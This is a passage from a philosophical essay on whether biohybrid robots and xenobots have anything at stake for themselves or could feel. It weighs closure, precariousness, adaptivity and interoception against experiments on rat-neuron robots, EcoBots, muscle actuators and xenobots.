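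Nasuto and Bishop imagine the man in Searle's Chinese room receiving a note that reads, "Are you hungry?" He could learn from the rule-book how the symbols for rice and bowl go together, but not which symbols express the state of his own stomach. He could exchange fluent notes about food and still starve if the people outside kept the door locked. Cameras and wheels connect a robot only to the outside world, but Nasuto and Bishop conclude that meaning also has to be grounded in a system's internal needs.

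Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, call such a robot weakly embodied. Engineers produce and organise its materials, sensors and motors and connect them to a controller. A strongly embodied system produces and sustains its own materials, control processes and physical structure through its own activity. This amounts to requiring closure of the whole body, including the controller.

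On this view, merely installing living cells as components does not make a robot strongly embodied. In a rat, a neuron is exposed to hormones, blood sugar and signals from the gut, and its activity helps the rat get food, which keeps the neuron alive. In a robot, a machine stimulates the neuron with electrical pulses and a technician feeds it. Bishop and Nasuto argue that the neuron's activity gets its significance from the whole organism, which engineers leave behind when they take the cell.

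In their earlier paper, Nasuto and Bishop also draw on a point about life support from the philosophers Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson. A body regulates itself, but someone else has to regulate a vat for the tissue inside it. Nasuto and Bishop think the equipment around a robot's cells is more like a vat than a body.

Nasuto and Bishop use the "zombie mouse" of their title to try to show that even a complete body may not be enough. In 2007 Karl Deisseroth's group shone light on genetically altered cells in the right side of a mouse's motor cortex. The mouse kept turning left until the light went off, then went back to exploring. Nasuto and Bishop imagine using this technique to make a mouse follow rules for answering questions in Chinese. An ordinary mouse moves because it needs something, whereas the movement imposed on the driven mouse burns energy and so creates a need.

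Engineers use the same technique to make the MIT swimmer's fins flap, so the comparison with muscle robots is close. When the light makes a mouse turn, the turning is not the mouse's own doing, but the mouse still has something at stake because it can be hungry or hurt. A person's control over a muscle robot is therefore a poor reason to deny that the robot feels. A better reason is that the muscle has no body that its contractions help to maintain. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) describe the zombie mouse as having no inner life at all, which goes well beyond what the light experiment suggests about real mice.

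### The robot with a rat-neuron controller

As evidence, Bishop and Nasuto cite a robot that Nasuto helped to build. *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain* (Warwick, Xydas and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team took brain tissue from rat embryos, separated the cells with enzymes and spread about 100,000 neurons over a grid of electrodes. Within an hour the neurons were growing towards their neighbours, and after a week they began to fire. They lived in an incubator at 37°C, where someone replaced half of their liquid twice a week. The robot was a small wheeled machine that received its commands by Bluetooth and did not carry the neurons.

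The team searched each culture for a pair of electrodes that could serve as input and output. A pulse at the input had to make neurons near the output fire within a tenth of a second more than 60 per cent of the time, and pulses anywhere else could set them off no more than 20 per cent of the time. The robot drove forward until its sonar detected a wall about 30 cm away, which triggered a pulse at the input. The robot turned whenever neurons fired at the output.

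Neurons in a dish also fire without any pulse, so the robot often turned for no visible reason. Over more than 100 trials, 46 per cent of its turns were prompt responses to a wall and the rest were spontaneous. When a simple electronic circuit replaced the neurons, 95 per cent of turns were responses to a wall. The neuron-driven robot seemed to get better at avoiding walls over time, but the team had not yet confirmed or measured the improvement.

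Bishop and Nasuto say the robot showed no evidence of independent agency or understanding. They call it a reductio of the idea that adding biological tissue to a computational system is enough to produce a mind.

A wall-avoidance experiment is weak support for that claim. Warwick and colleagues reported no test for agency. They allowed that some of the spontaneous turns might be responses to "some thought in the culture", but random firing would explain the turns equally well.

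If the neurons had had any agency, the set-up would also have hidden it. The team decided that firing at one electrode meant "turn", and the neurons received the same food whether the robot turned or crashed. If somebody secretly used a sleeping man's heartbeat to steer a toy car, the car's route would show no sign of his agency, but it would be a mistake to conclude that he had none.

A better experiment would make the food supply depend on what the robot did. One culture would get fresh liquid only when its robot reached a feeding station. A second would get the same liquid at the same times, wherever its own robot went. If the first robot learned to find the station and the second did not, the neurons would at least be acting in a way that kept them alive, though this would not prove that anything felt hungry. Learning of some kind seems possible, since Nasuto and Bishop describe how Steve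 Potter's group trained a culture to steer in a chosen direction by varying the stimulation according to how it behaved.

Nasuto and Bishop were more optimistic about the neurons in an earlier paper. They reported that the cultures had working synapses for acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention and memory, and patterns of connection resembling those in an intact cortex. They concluded that the cultures could in principle support functions like these in a suitable body. If so, the crude connection between the neurons and the robot could explain any failure to show agency.

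A single mindless machine containing living neurons would refute the claim that all machines containing living neurons have minds. But the rat-neuron robot is clearly mindless only to people who already accept that a mind needs a self-maintaining body, so it illustrates Bishop and Nasuto's theory without providing much evidence for it.

One example in their paper makes the theory harder to apply. *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when jolted but responds less and less if the jolts continue. Calcium signals inside the cell cause this learning by altering the receptors on its surface. Bishop and Nasuto present *Stentor* as a clear case of learning that is part of a living cell's own chemistry. But rat neurons also maintain themselves, and they learn by similar means, as Bishop and Nasuto point out. If self-maintaining chemistry gives *Stentor* something at stake,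 it is not obvious why a neuron in a dish would have nothing at stake.

They could answer that *Stentor* is a whole organism and a neuron is only a part. *Stentor* does find its own food, while a neuron relies on a body to deliver it. The neuron therefore has less control over its survival, but it has no less to lose. The more defensible conclusion is that the robot does not automatically share whatever stakes its cells have.

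### Objections from kittens, hearts and pacemakers

Closure allows food to come from outside, so the sugary liquid around a robot's muscle doesn't show that the robot lacks a metabolism of its own. Newborn kittens also depend on others to feed them, and nobody thinks this means they have nothing at stake.

Technicians control the temperature, oxygen and acidity of the liquid around the muscle, which in an animal is work for the lungs, kidneys and other organs. But machines do some of the same work for a premature baby, who may depend on an incubator for warmth, a ventilator for breath and a tube for milk. The baby can plainly be hurt, so depending on outside life support doesn't rule out having something at stake. The important difference is that the baby's heart, liver, blood and bones still maintain each other, whereas a sheet of muscle on gel has no other tissues to maintain or be maintained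 by.

A heart transplant tests the idea that a living system must produce its own parts. The patient did not make the new heart, and a surgeon installed it much as an engineer installs muscle in a robot, yet it becomes part of the patient. The patient's blood feeds the heart's cells as they rebuild themselves, and the heart pumps the blood that keeps the rest of the patient alive. Where a part came from therefore cannot be what matters, and a sensible version of strong embodiment would depend on how the parts sustain each other now.

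It would also have to separate maintenance from control. According to the McGovern Institute, Hugh Herr's group at MIT has turned existing muscle into a fatigue-resistant motor that works inside the body under computer control. The group's paper, *A myoneural actuator with engineered biophysics for implantable biohybrid systems*, adds that the engineers can temporarily stop the muscle's nerve signals from reaching the central nervous system. A computer then controls the muscle while the animal's blood continues to feed it. By the closure test, the muscle still belongs to the animal. If so, a muscle robot does not fail the test just because a computer controls it.

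The body does not maintain a pacemaker. The heart depends on it, but a surgeon has to replace it when its battery runs down. The patient still counts as a self-maintaining system because almost all the other parts of the body help maintain one another. The proportions are reversed in a muscle-driven robot, where the muscle is the only living part and the many other parts have to come from a supplier.

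That comparison makes dependence look like a matter of degree, and it suggests that engineers could reach closure gradually by replacing supplied parts with self-maintaining ones. Bishop and Nasuto deny this. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described a living system as a loop of processes that produce one another:

- Metabolism, *f*, turns food *A* into products *B*.
- Repair, Φ, uses *B* to make new *f*, since enzymes wear out.
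- A further process, β, makes new Φ, and *B* in turn supplies β.

Every part of the loop that makes other parts is itself made within the loop, and only the food comes from outside. Bishop and Nasuto cite a proof by Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, that a system either has such a loop or lacks it. They write, "There is no partial closure," and compare trying to create the loop by adding parts to trying to reach the Moon by stacking bricks.

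The proof concerns an abstract network, so applying it to a real body requires deciding what the network includes. If it must include everything the body relies on to make or regulate anything, then a patient with a pacemaker is not closed. Healthy people may not be closed either, since they can't make vitamin B12, which enzymes reuse, more like a tool than a fuel. If a closed loop somewhere inside the system is enough, then people pass, but so does a muscle robot, because each of its muscle cells contains such a loop.

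Between these extremes, one has to judge how much of the whole the loop covers, which is a matter of degree. Stakes may still appear only at some threshold, but Louie's result doesn't locate that threshold or show that having something at stake is all-or-nothing in the way the algebra is.

Current muscle robots are far from any plausible threshold, so the dispute doesn't affect their score, though it matters for robots that engineers might build next.

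### Whether the feedback fibres feel anything for the robot

The Northwestern walker's conductive fibres measure how its muscles contract, and a controller adjusts the stimulation to reduce fatigue. *Integrated Closed-loop Control of Bio-actuation for Proprioceptive Bio-hybrid Robots* (2024) describes a similar approach with a soft, fibre-shaped sensor and calls the resulting robots "proprioceptive". Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. The term seems fair for a system that measures a muscle's stretch and uses the result to control its movement.

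Interoception requires more, because it concerns the body's internal condition. Animal muscles contain fine nerve endings that respond to acid and other by-products of hard work. Their signals make the heart beat faster and breathing deepen, which brings the muscle more oxygen. The animal thus detects a threat to its muscle and acts to reduce it.

A muscle's movement is only indirect evidence of its condition. A muscle may contract weakly because it is tired, short of oxygen or coming off its skeleton, and its measured movement would be much the same in each case. The right response would depend on the cause, since rest might help a tired muscle but not one that is coming loose.

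The engineers treat the fibres partly as instruments. Xie and colleagues compared an earlier version to a resistive strain gauge, a standard engineering sensor, and calibrated it against a device that measures force. Thompson reports that researchers could monitor such muscles' "health and function" while testing new drugs. In such tests, the readings would inform the researchers but would not affect what the robot does.

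The feedback controller acts on the readings without a person's help, rather than only reporting them. It may even spare the muscle some fatigue. But engineers chose steady performance as its goal, and could reprogram it to work the muscle to exhaustion without making it a worse controller. The fibres give the robot a basic form of proprioception. They would contribute to interoception if the controller also measured oxygen and sugar and could obtain more of both for the muscle.

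### Robots that run on microbes

The EcoBots, a series of robots from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, come closer to having a metabolism that serves the whole machine. They run on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen. *EcoBot-II*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, describes a robot whose fuel cells used bacteria from sewage sludge and oxygen from the air. These cells powered the robot's sensing, information processing, communication and movement.

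In *EcoBot-III*, Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues added an artificial digestive system and designed the robot to collect its own food and water. According to Scientific American, the robot could also remove waste that would otherwise have poisoned its microbes. CORDIS's *waste powers autonomous robots* reports that the team fed the EcoBots food waste and later urine.

EcoBot-III's behaviour helps keep its living part alive, which is not true of any current muscle robot. If it stopped collecting food and removing waste, the microbes would eventually die and the robot would lose power. The bacteria and the machine depend on each other, and the researchers reasonably describe the earlier EcoBot-II as a primitive symbiosis.

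This partnership is unequal, however. The machine's digestive system directs food to the bacteria, which use it to grow and divide. The bacteria supply the digestive system with electricity but don't repair it, and they can't replace a pump that wears out. By Jonas's distinction between food and fuel, what the robot takes in is therefore food for the bacteria, because it becomes part of them, but only fuel for the rest of the machine.

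EcoBot-III is precarious in a limited sense. Its microbial power supply dies if the robot stops working, but its frame, motors and circuits remain, and an engineer could restart it with fresh sludge. Food can't revive an animal that has starved to death, because starvation destroys the organs that would have used it. The EcoBots show that a whole machine can run on metabolism without using it to rebuild itself, and metabolic views require that rebuilding for feeling.

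### What a muscle robot would need

The easiest condition to add might be precariousness. *Biohybrid Tendons* lists pumps driven by living muscle among the field's achievements. If such a pump pushed nutrient liquid through channels in its own muscle, the muscle would have to keep contracting to stay alive. If it stopped, at least the cells too deep in the tissue to get oxygen from the surface would lose their supply, much as a tuna does when it stops swimming. An experimenter could confirm this by stopping the muscle-driven pump and comparing its muscle with an identical one supplied by a mechanical pump.

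For adaptivity and interoception, the robot would need a sensor for oxygen or sugar in the muscle, connected so that a shortage made the pump work faster or the robot look for food. The threshold for responding would have to reflect what the muscle needs to survive, not just how fast an engineer wants the robot to move. Most of this seems feasible with existing parts, although the food would have to be something muscle can use, and muscle can't live on the electricity that an EcoBot's bacteria supply.

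Closure would be much harder, because a muscle robot would need cells that continually rebuild its skeleton, as connective tissue cells do in animals by producing collagen. *Biohybrid robot with skeletal muscle tissue covered with a collagen structure* describes a robot with a collagen casing that kept its muscle moist in air. For closure, the robot's own cells would have to maintain the casing, and the casing would have to help keep those cells alive.

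The controller would also need to be part of this mutual upkeep. A living controller would have to respond to the muscle's condition and depend on the muscle for its own food and oxygen. The University of Illinois' *Grainger Engineers Advance Field of Biohybrid Robotics* describes a crawler in which living neurons formed working connections with muscle and made it contract. Pulses of blue light from tiny onboard lamps triggered the neurons, so movement was still controlled from outside.

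*Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators* describes the field's ultimate goal as muscle devices that regulate their own activity and keep working over long periods. That goal is more modest than closure because the devices in the review would rely partly on artificial sensors and controls. Such a robot could run for years and still need someone to replace its electrodes. To meet all five conditions, it would have to grow those parts or do without them, unless some non-living material could help repair itself.

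## Whether xenobots have anything at stake for themselves

A xenobot has no gel or electrodes, so the objection that metabolism belongs to only one of its parts does not apply. But its 3,000 living cells might each have something to lose without forming a single individual that does. The mussels in a bucket all metabolize, for example, but nothing is bad for the group except what is bad for the mussels in it.

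A xenobot is more unified than a muscle-driven robot. Its whole body meets the conditions of material turnover and precariousness, and probably closure, so it comes much closer to meeting all the conditions than any muscle-driven robot does. Nobody has yet shown that it meets the conditions of adaptivity or interoception.

### Scoring the cells and the whole body

| Condition | Cells | Whole xenobot |
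|---|---|---|
| Material turnover | Yes | Yes, using stored yolk |
| Closure | Yes | Probably, at least for its skin |
| Precariousness | Yes | Yes, especially in fresh water |
| Adaptivity | Yes | Not shown |
| Interoception | Within each cell, at most | Not shown |

The cells get the same scores as lab-grown muscle cells, for the same reasons. The scores for the whole body need more explanation.

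Yolk counts as food in Jonas's sense because the xenobot's cells break down the yolk's proteins and build their own from the pieces. The yolk is inside the xenobot from the start, so the body takes in little except oxygen and water. But a chick in its egg also lives on yolk for three weeks, and nobody doubts that it has a metabolism.

Closure requires parts that maintain each other. According to *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), the skin of a plain xenobot includes ionocytes, which control its salt levels, and small cells thought to release serotonin, which makes the cilia beat faster. The skin cells also seal together into a barrier that stops salts from leaking out as fast as the ionocytes take them up, and the right level of salt keeps the barrier cells alive. The barrier and the ionocytes therefore seem to maintain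 each other, as a heart and blood vessels do.

That conclusion comes from what the same cells do in a tadpole and would need testing in a xenobot. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose a procedure for such tests. An investigator first maps which parts produce or repair which others and lists everything that people supply, then disables one part at a time. The case for closure weakens if the system does not need the part, cannot restore it, or gets it from the experimenter.

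The scalpel experiments were a partial test of this kind, since the xenobots restored their own boundary. As a further test, researchers could destroy the ionocytes and see whether new ones form. The C shape would do badly on such a test, because Blackiston carved it with a hot wire and nothing inside the xenobot produces it.

A xenobot's body is itself precarious only if its cells depend on what they do together. It isn't enough that the body falls apart when every cell stops metabolizing, since the same is true of the mussels. In fresh water, the cells do depend on each other. Frog cells are saltier than a pond, so water seeps into an exposed cell, which swells and may burst, and the skin protects the cells beneath it. In the mild salt water that laboratories use, loose cells survive on their own for long enough to form new xenobots, so they depend less on each other and the body is less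 precarious.

### Whether closing a wound is self-defence

When Blackiston and colleagues cut xenobots open, each cut reduced the safety margin *h*, and the closing of the wound restored it. This recovery counts as adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense only if the cells were responding to the danger itself.

*AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes the edges of a xenobot's wound contracting. Embryonic frog skin does something very similar whenever it has a free edge. Fotowat and colleagues report that a freshly cut animal cap curls into a bowl and closes into a ball in about half an hour. No xenobot exists yet at that stage, so the closing can't be defending one. The closing that repairs a xenobot also creates it, and the simplest explanation of both is that skin cells pull together when they have an exposed edge.

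This explanation doesn't show that the wound is harmless to the xenobot. A kitten's skin cells also close cuts mainly by responding to what is next to them, and nobody concludes that the cut is harmless to the kitten. But the kitten's response goes beyond its skin. The kitten licks the cut and avoids using the injured paw. Its healing also depends on the rest of its body, and slows if the kitten is starving.

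A body is robust if it returns to its earlier state after damage. It is adaptive if its response also depends on how close the damage has brought it to breaking down.

An experimenter could test whether a xenobot's cells respond to the edge of a wound or to the danger the wound poses by making the same cut in fresh water and in water as salty as the cells. An open wound exposes the inner cells to swelling in fresh water but does much less harm in the salty water. If wounds closed equally fast in both, the cells would probably be responding to the edge. Faster closure in fresh water would be some evidence of adaptivity, provided that swelling wasn't simply pushing the edges together. A harder test would use a xenobot short of energy with two wounds. If it consistently closed the more dangerous wound first, a purely local explanation would be difficult to maintain.

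### Responses to sound, chemicals and electricity

A xenobot might protect itself by changing how it swims. Pai and colleagues filmed seven mature xenobots for ten minutes before, during and after a vibration at 300 Hz. The xenobots swam in circles before the vibration, swam faster and straighter during it, and went back to circling afterwards. Nine xenobots that were a day old and had not yet grown cilia stayed still throughout, so the vibration was not simply pushing the mature ones along.

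Embryos of the same age as the swimmers did not respond, but the team had given them tricaine, an anaesthetic, to stop their muscles from twitching. Tricaine leaves cilia working but blocks sensory-motor responses, so it may have blocked the response the team was looking for. In any case, nobody has shown that the vibration threatened the xenobots or that swimming straighter helped them.

Chemicals can have longer-lasting effects. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct* (Cowing, 2026) describes a study in which researchers briefly exposed xenobots to ATP or to an extract of frog embryo cells. Each substance changed how the xenobots swam and left its own long-term traces in their physiology and gene activity. The researchers call these traces memories. The cilia kept beating as before, but the pattern of flow around the body changed.

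These results are suggestive because injured cells leak ATP and other contents, and a xenobot could in principle use these substances as a warning. To show that it does, the researchers would need to find that the change in swimming makes injury less likely, for example because the xenobot later avoids the place where it met the extract. The swimming tests were small, with four xenobots for the extract and five for ATP.

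A much larger set of recordings gives no sign of self-protection. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026) analysed 155 xenobots, each given one electrical pulse lasting 1 to 327 seconds. Among those already swimming, none of the 22 given a pulse of 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes, while 17 of the 19 given more than 220 seconds did.

An animal that survived a harmful shock might turn away or try something new. The xenobots reversed their direction of turning about 17 per cent of the time, however long the pulse had been. The team also looked for kinds of movement that appeared only after the pulse. Of the later recordings, 0.7 per cent looked unusual, fewer than the 1 per cent expected by chance.

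This does not prove that xenobots never protect themselves. A xenobot that stops might be injured, or it might be saving energy while its cells recover. Le and colleagues also left out the footage taken during the pulse, when bubbles and the electric field could move things, so they would have missed any attempt to escape then.

Their study also found that a xenobot's speed drifts over tens of minutes without any stimulus, which could mislead anyone who tests only a few xenobots. When the team marked imaginary pulses in the recordings made before the real ones, one statistical method gave false positives for at least a fifth of them, when the rate should have been about 5 per cent. Drift is a less likely explanation of the response to sound, because the xenobots went back to circling when the sound stopped.

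### Living on a fixed supply of yolk

An unfed xenobot dies when its yolk runs out, if nothing else kills it sooner. It cannot eat, but an organism that cannot eat can still have something at stake. An adult luna moth has no working mouth and lives for about a week on fat it stored as a caterpillar. It still struggles if a spider catches it, and by escaping it can live out the days it has left.

A xenobot could delay its death by using yolk more slowly. If a xenobot with six days left used a fifth less yolk per day, it would live a day and a half longer. Swimming looks like a good activity to cut back on, since it brings the xenobot no food and the walking xenobots survived without cilia.

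Researchers could check whether xenobots slow down as their yolk runs low. Slowing down alone would not show that a xenobot regulates its energy use, because a torch also dims as its battery runs down. A xenobot that regulated its energy use would slow down while its cells could still make enough ATP for full speed, and speed up again if researchers fed it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest a stricter test for whether a system acts on an internal signal about its own future. Applied to a xenobot, the signal might be a molecule whose level tracks the remaining energy. Let *L*₀ be the error in predicting the xenobot's survival from its surroundings and behaviour, and *L*₁ the error after adding the signal. The predictive gain is

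*G*ₚ = *L*₀ − *L*₁

The investigator then blocks the signal, taking care not to damage the cells in other ways, and measures how much less the xenobot does to preserve itself. Both results have to be positive. A torch would pass only the predictive half of the test, because its battery voltage predicts when it will go out but the torch does nothing to preserve itself in response.

A xenobot could pass the whole test even if each of its cells were responding only to its own condition. A muscle cell short of ATP uses less energy, and skin cells can do the same. If thousands of skin cells each slow their own cilia, the xenobot slows down without any coordination between them. To test for coordination, an experimenter could shut down energy production in one half of a xenobot and watch the cilia on the other half. If those well-supplied cells changed their activity in a way that kept the whole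 xenobot alive for longer, the condition of one part would be guiding the behaviour of the rest. That would be evidence of interoception as well as adaptivity.

The alternative to saving yolk is finding food. Coghlan and Leins point out in *Living robots* that xenobots live longer in nutrient-rich liquid. Their cells can presumably absorb some of the nutrients. An experimenter could put nutrients on one side of a dish and see where the xenobots go. They might gather on that side just because the liquid there is thicker and slows them down. The evidence that they were seeking food would be stronger if xenobots low on yolk headed for the nutrients while recently fed ones did not, and if those low on yolk ignored an equally thick liquid without nutrients.

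*Trichoplax*, a flat sea animal about a millimetre across, has no nerves or muscles, but it glides on cilia, stops when it reaches algae and digests them. It is therefore reasonable to ask for similar behaviour from xenobots, which have not yet shown it.

Adding nerve cells might help give xenobots something at stake. Fotowat and colleagues placed young nerve cells inside animal caps before the caps closed, to make what they call neurobots. The cells matured into working neurons, some of which grew towards the surface, where they might influence the cilia. In half-hour recordings, 46 neurobots tended to be more active than 48 plain xenobots and moved in more complex ways.

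Neurons provide interoception only if they respond to the body's own condition. The team has not been able to link particular nerve activity to particular movements, partly because no two neurobots grew the same network. Unfed neurobots live for about nine or ten days, as long as the plain xenobots in the study. If the neurons were helping to ration the yolk, one might expect neurobots to live longer. But neurons use a lot of energy, which could cancel out any saving.

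### Functions with and without a history

Saying that a xenobot closes a wound to defend itself implies that the closing has a purpose. Philosophers of biology disagree about where such purposes come from.

On selected-effects accounts, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed, a trait's function is whatever it did in earlier organisms that made natural selection favour it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive and reproduce. On this view, a xenobot's overall shape and its swimming have no function, since it has no xenobot ancestors in which selection could have favoured them. Levin agrees about the history, writing in *Biological Robots* that "there has never been selection to form a functional xenobot".

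The xenobot's parts do have functions on this view. Cilia have the function of moving fluid over an embryo's skin, and skin has the function of closing cuts, because embryos with such skin survived. The cells keep these functions in a dish. But selection favoured wound closure because it helped frogs survive, so when a xenobot's skin closes a cut, it performs its function, but that function is not to preserve xenobots.

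The C-shaped xenobots are a harder case, because an algorithm selected their shape for its success in replication. But the real xenobots did not inherit the C from the simulated ones, and they do not pass it on. Like a corkscrew, the C has a function only because it does what its designers wanted, and that function does not make replication good for the xenobot.

Organisational accounts define a trait's function by what the trait does now. According to Mossio and Bich, a trait has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation that maintains the trait. A xenobot can therefore have functions without any ancestors, but each trait has to be assessed separately. The sealed skin has a function, and so does the closed, rounded form, because it leaves no edge where inner cells lie exposed. Swimming, the behaviour that makes a xenobot look most alive, probably has none, since it brings in no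 food and xenobots can live without cilia. It might still help by bringing oxygen-rich water to the skin. Experimenters could test this by stopping the cilia of some xenobots in still water and comparing their lifespans with those of swimmers. If both groups lived equally long, swimming would not be helping to keep xenobots alive.

The choice between these accounts affects whether a xenobot can be said to have anything at stake. If a system needed selected functions of its own to have something at stake, a xenobot as a whole would have nothing at stake. But suppose an exact copy of a kitten came into existence by chance. Its parts would have no selected functions because it would have no ancestors, yet it would be strange to conclude that being burned could not be bad for it.

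Supporters of selected effects can accept that the copy's parts lack functions, because their theory is about what traits are for, not what is good for the individual. These can also differ in ordinary animals. A honeybee's barbed sting catches in a mammal's skin and tears out of the bee, killing it. Selection favoured the sting because it protects the colony. If a trait can have a function and still kill its owner, a xenobot's lack of selected functions is weak evidence that it has nothing to lose.

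Organisational functions come closer to giving a system something at stake, since they contribute to its continued existence. Critics object that organisational accounts of function do not identify who benefits. This is a difficulty with xenobots because the sealed skin holds the ball together and also keeps each inner cell alive, so the beneficiary could be the whole xenobot or its individual cells.

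A useful case would be one in which something that preserves a xenobot's body harms its cells. Damaged cells in an animal often destroy themselves, which protects the rest of the body. If cells in a xenobot did this and the xenobot lived longer as a result, its survival would be harder to explain as thousands of cells each preserving itself. Even then, the cells would be using a response that evolved in frogs and their ancestors, so a selected-effects theorist could still deny that the response's function was to preserve a xenobot.

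### Whether a xenobot is an organism

An organism is the usual example of a living thing with interests of its own, so it may seem that biologists could settle the matter by deciding whether xenobots are organisms. The four scientists who made them do not agree. In *Biological Robots*, each gives a separate account:

- Kriegman treats "xenobot" as another name for a reconfigurable organism, which the team defines as a living system that someone has rearranged for a particular purpose.
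- Levin calls a xenobot a proto-organism, which frog skin cells form by default when they no longer receive instructions from the rest of the embryo.
- Josh Bongard, a computer scientist, describes it as "a particular set of trajectories through frog attractor space", meaning roughly one of the stable forms that frog cells can develop into.
- Blackiston denies that it is an organism and prefers "biomachine", a word he reserves for systems that people design or use for a purpose. He would call an unmodified ball of skin an animal cap.

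All of these accounts concern how a xenobot arises or what people do with it, not whether it maintains itself, so they can't show whether it has anything at stake. On Blackiston's definition, an animal cap could become a biomachine when somebody found a use for it, even if the cap itself didn't change. He also points out that biologists have no agreed working definition of "organism", so the disagreement is partly about words.

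Coghlan and Leins use a test that is more relevant to metabolic views. They suggest that xenobots are "life-forms" but not organisms, because they lack an organism's integrated and more extensive self-maintenance. They added that xenobots could not reproduce, which the replication experiments later put in doubt. But their main reason is still a good one, because a xenobot has no gut to refill its stores and its cells do not seem to be making one. Pai and colleagues searched the genes that were unusually active in xenobots and found none of the main ones that produce an embryo's inner tissues or lay out its front and back. The cells do not appear to be rebuilding a frog, though they may still be maintaining the xenobot itself.

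Publicity has not clarified the question. A Tufts University headline about neurobots reads *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System*. Pai and colleagues, however, say only that plain xenobots are functionally closer to a proto-organism than to a typical organoid, a lab-grown piece of tissue that resembles part of an organ. Blackiston has complained that some articles credited xenobots with cognition, and he had his name removed from several that he thought misrepresented the findings.

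López-Díaz and Gershenson advise against simply calling xenobots organisms, robots or agents. They propose treating xenobots as candidate "neomachines", built systems whose important abilities depend on links between sensing and action that the living material organizes for itself. They regard xenobots as "stress tests" for their theory of agency rather than decisive evidence for it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish several abilities that the word "organism" tends to combine. In their theory, a system is autonomous if it maintains the structures it needs to continue. It is goal-directed if it steers itself towards conditions in which it can survive, and it is an agent if it also acts on an internal anticipation of what will happen. A xenobot arguably has some autonomy. López-Díaz and Gershenson allow that keeping a stable shape under disturbance may show goal-directedness, which is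 easier to achieve than Di Paolo's adaptivity. The experiments on wounds, sound, chemicals and electricity do not show that a xenobot anticipates anything.

The philosophers Argyris Arnellos and Alvaro Moreno maintain that a many-celled agent needs a regulatory centre. If it does, a plain xenobot could never qualify as an agent, although a neurobot might. Stuart Newman and colleagues object that this requirement would exclude plausible cases such as placozoans. The placozoan *Trichoplax* supports their objection, because it adjusts its movement to food without any obvious centre. If they are right, a xenobot's lack of nerves does not rule out agency, but the xenobot would still have to do something comparable to what *Trichoplax* does.

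Seth treats xenobots as evidence of what living material can do, and calls them and anthrobots "quasi-agential". He stresses that their abilities differ from those expected of the same cells in their usual place. He contrasts this flexibility with computer hardware and with the idea that living things mostly carry out instructions stored in their genes.

Seth sees no direct link between xenobots and consciousness yet. This fits his wider view that conscious experience brings together signals from the body and the world to help an organism survive. Xenobots have no known way of doing this, so he can regard them as alive without regarding them as conscious. A xenobot that sensed its yolk was running low and swam towards food would be a harder case for him.

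## From having something at stake to feeling it

If a future xenobot swam towards nutrients only when its yolk ran low, and lived longer as a result, there would be good reason to think it had something at stake. A kitten low on energy would feel hungry, but the xenobot might respond without feeling anything, as a liver does when it releases sugar into the blood.

Some theorists think that being alive is enough for feeling, or nearly enough. If they are right, existing xenobots may already feel something. Others think that feeling also requires a nervous system, or a kind of learning that biologists have found only in animals with nervous systems. They would doubt that even the improved xenobot feels anything.

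### Whether single cells feel

Nick Lane's proposal begins with the way bacteria get their energy. A bacterium pumps protons out through its membrane, which leaves the inside negatively charged, and uses the flow of protons back in to make ATP. The voltage *V* across the membrane is only about 0.15 volts. But the membrane's thickness *d* is about five millionths of a millimetre, so the electric field across it is enormous:

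*E* = *V*/*d* ≈ 30 million volts per metre

Metabolism produces this voltage and runs on it, so almost any trouble in the cell changes it. *What is a feeling*, in which Lane sets out the proposal, calls the voltage "uniquely sensitive to global changes in cell state". A bacterium may have to decide at once whether to move, but switching genes on takes minutes or hours. Lane suggests that the changing fields around the membrane sum up the cell's condition fast enough to guide the choice. He takes a feeling to be an organism's best guess about its own state in the world, so a failing membrane would presumably feel bad to the organism.

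A laptop's voltage also falls as its battery drains, and the laptop may shut itself down in response, but nobody thinks it feels anything. Lane could reply that the laptop's voltage depends only on the battery's charge, and that a separate circuit has to read it. In a bacterium, the voltage depends on the whole metabolism and acts directly on the machinery in the membrane. This explains why the voltage would make a good signal, but not why the cell would feel it.

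Lane also draws on research into anaesthetics, which abolish feeling in animals and disturb mitochondria. Mitochondria descend from bacteria and make most of the ATP in animal cells. But neurons need a lot of ATP, so disturbing mitochondria might abolish feeling simply by silencing neurons.

The psychologist Arthur Reber argues from evolution that the first cells were conscious and that bacteria are sentient today. In *A bull-session with bacteria* (Reber, 2019), a playful piece about his book on the subject, he imagines interviewing two bacteria about their own consciousness. Anyone who thinks that feeling began later, perhaps with the first brains, has to explain how it arose in creatures whose parents had none. Reber thinks nobody can explain this, and he avoids the problem by putting feeling at the start of life.

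According to a forum transcript headed *Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC) model of biological consciousness*, a questioner at one of Reber's talks objected that explaining what a cell can do leaves open how and why it feels, and that moving the problem back to one ancient cell makes it no easier. The objection seems right. Reber still needs a step from chemistry without feeling to a cell with feeling, and his opponents also need only one such step.

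Evan Thompson, the philosopher who worked with Di Paolo on precariousness, is more cautious. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he asked whether the enactive account of life implies biopsychism. Enactivists already say that organisms deal with their surroundings as good or bad for themselves. Thompson thinks there is a plausible case that organisms also feel them as good or bad, but that a gap remains between having values and feeling them. On his account, a xenobot that regulated itself as a whole would be a serious candidate for sentience, though not a settled one. A sheet of muscle does not regulate itself as a whole, so the question would arise only for its cells.

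### From feeling cells to a feeling body

Lane's and Reber's views apply to cells, so they hardly distinguish between a xenobot, a muscle-driven robot and a dish of spare muscle. If every living cell feels, a xenobot contains thousands of things that feel, but the xenobot as a whole may not, just as a bucket of mussels may not feel even if each mussel does.

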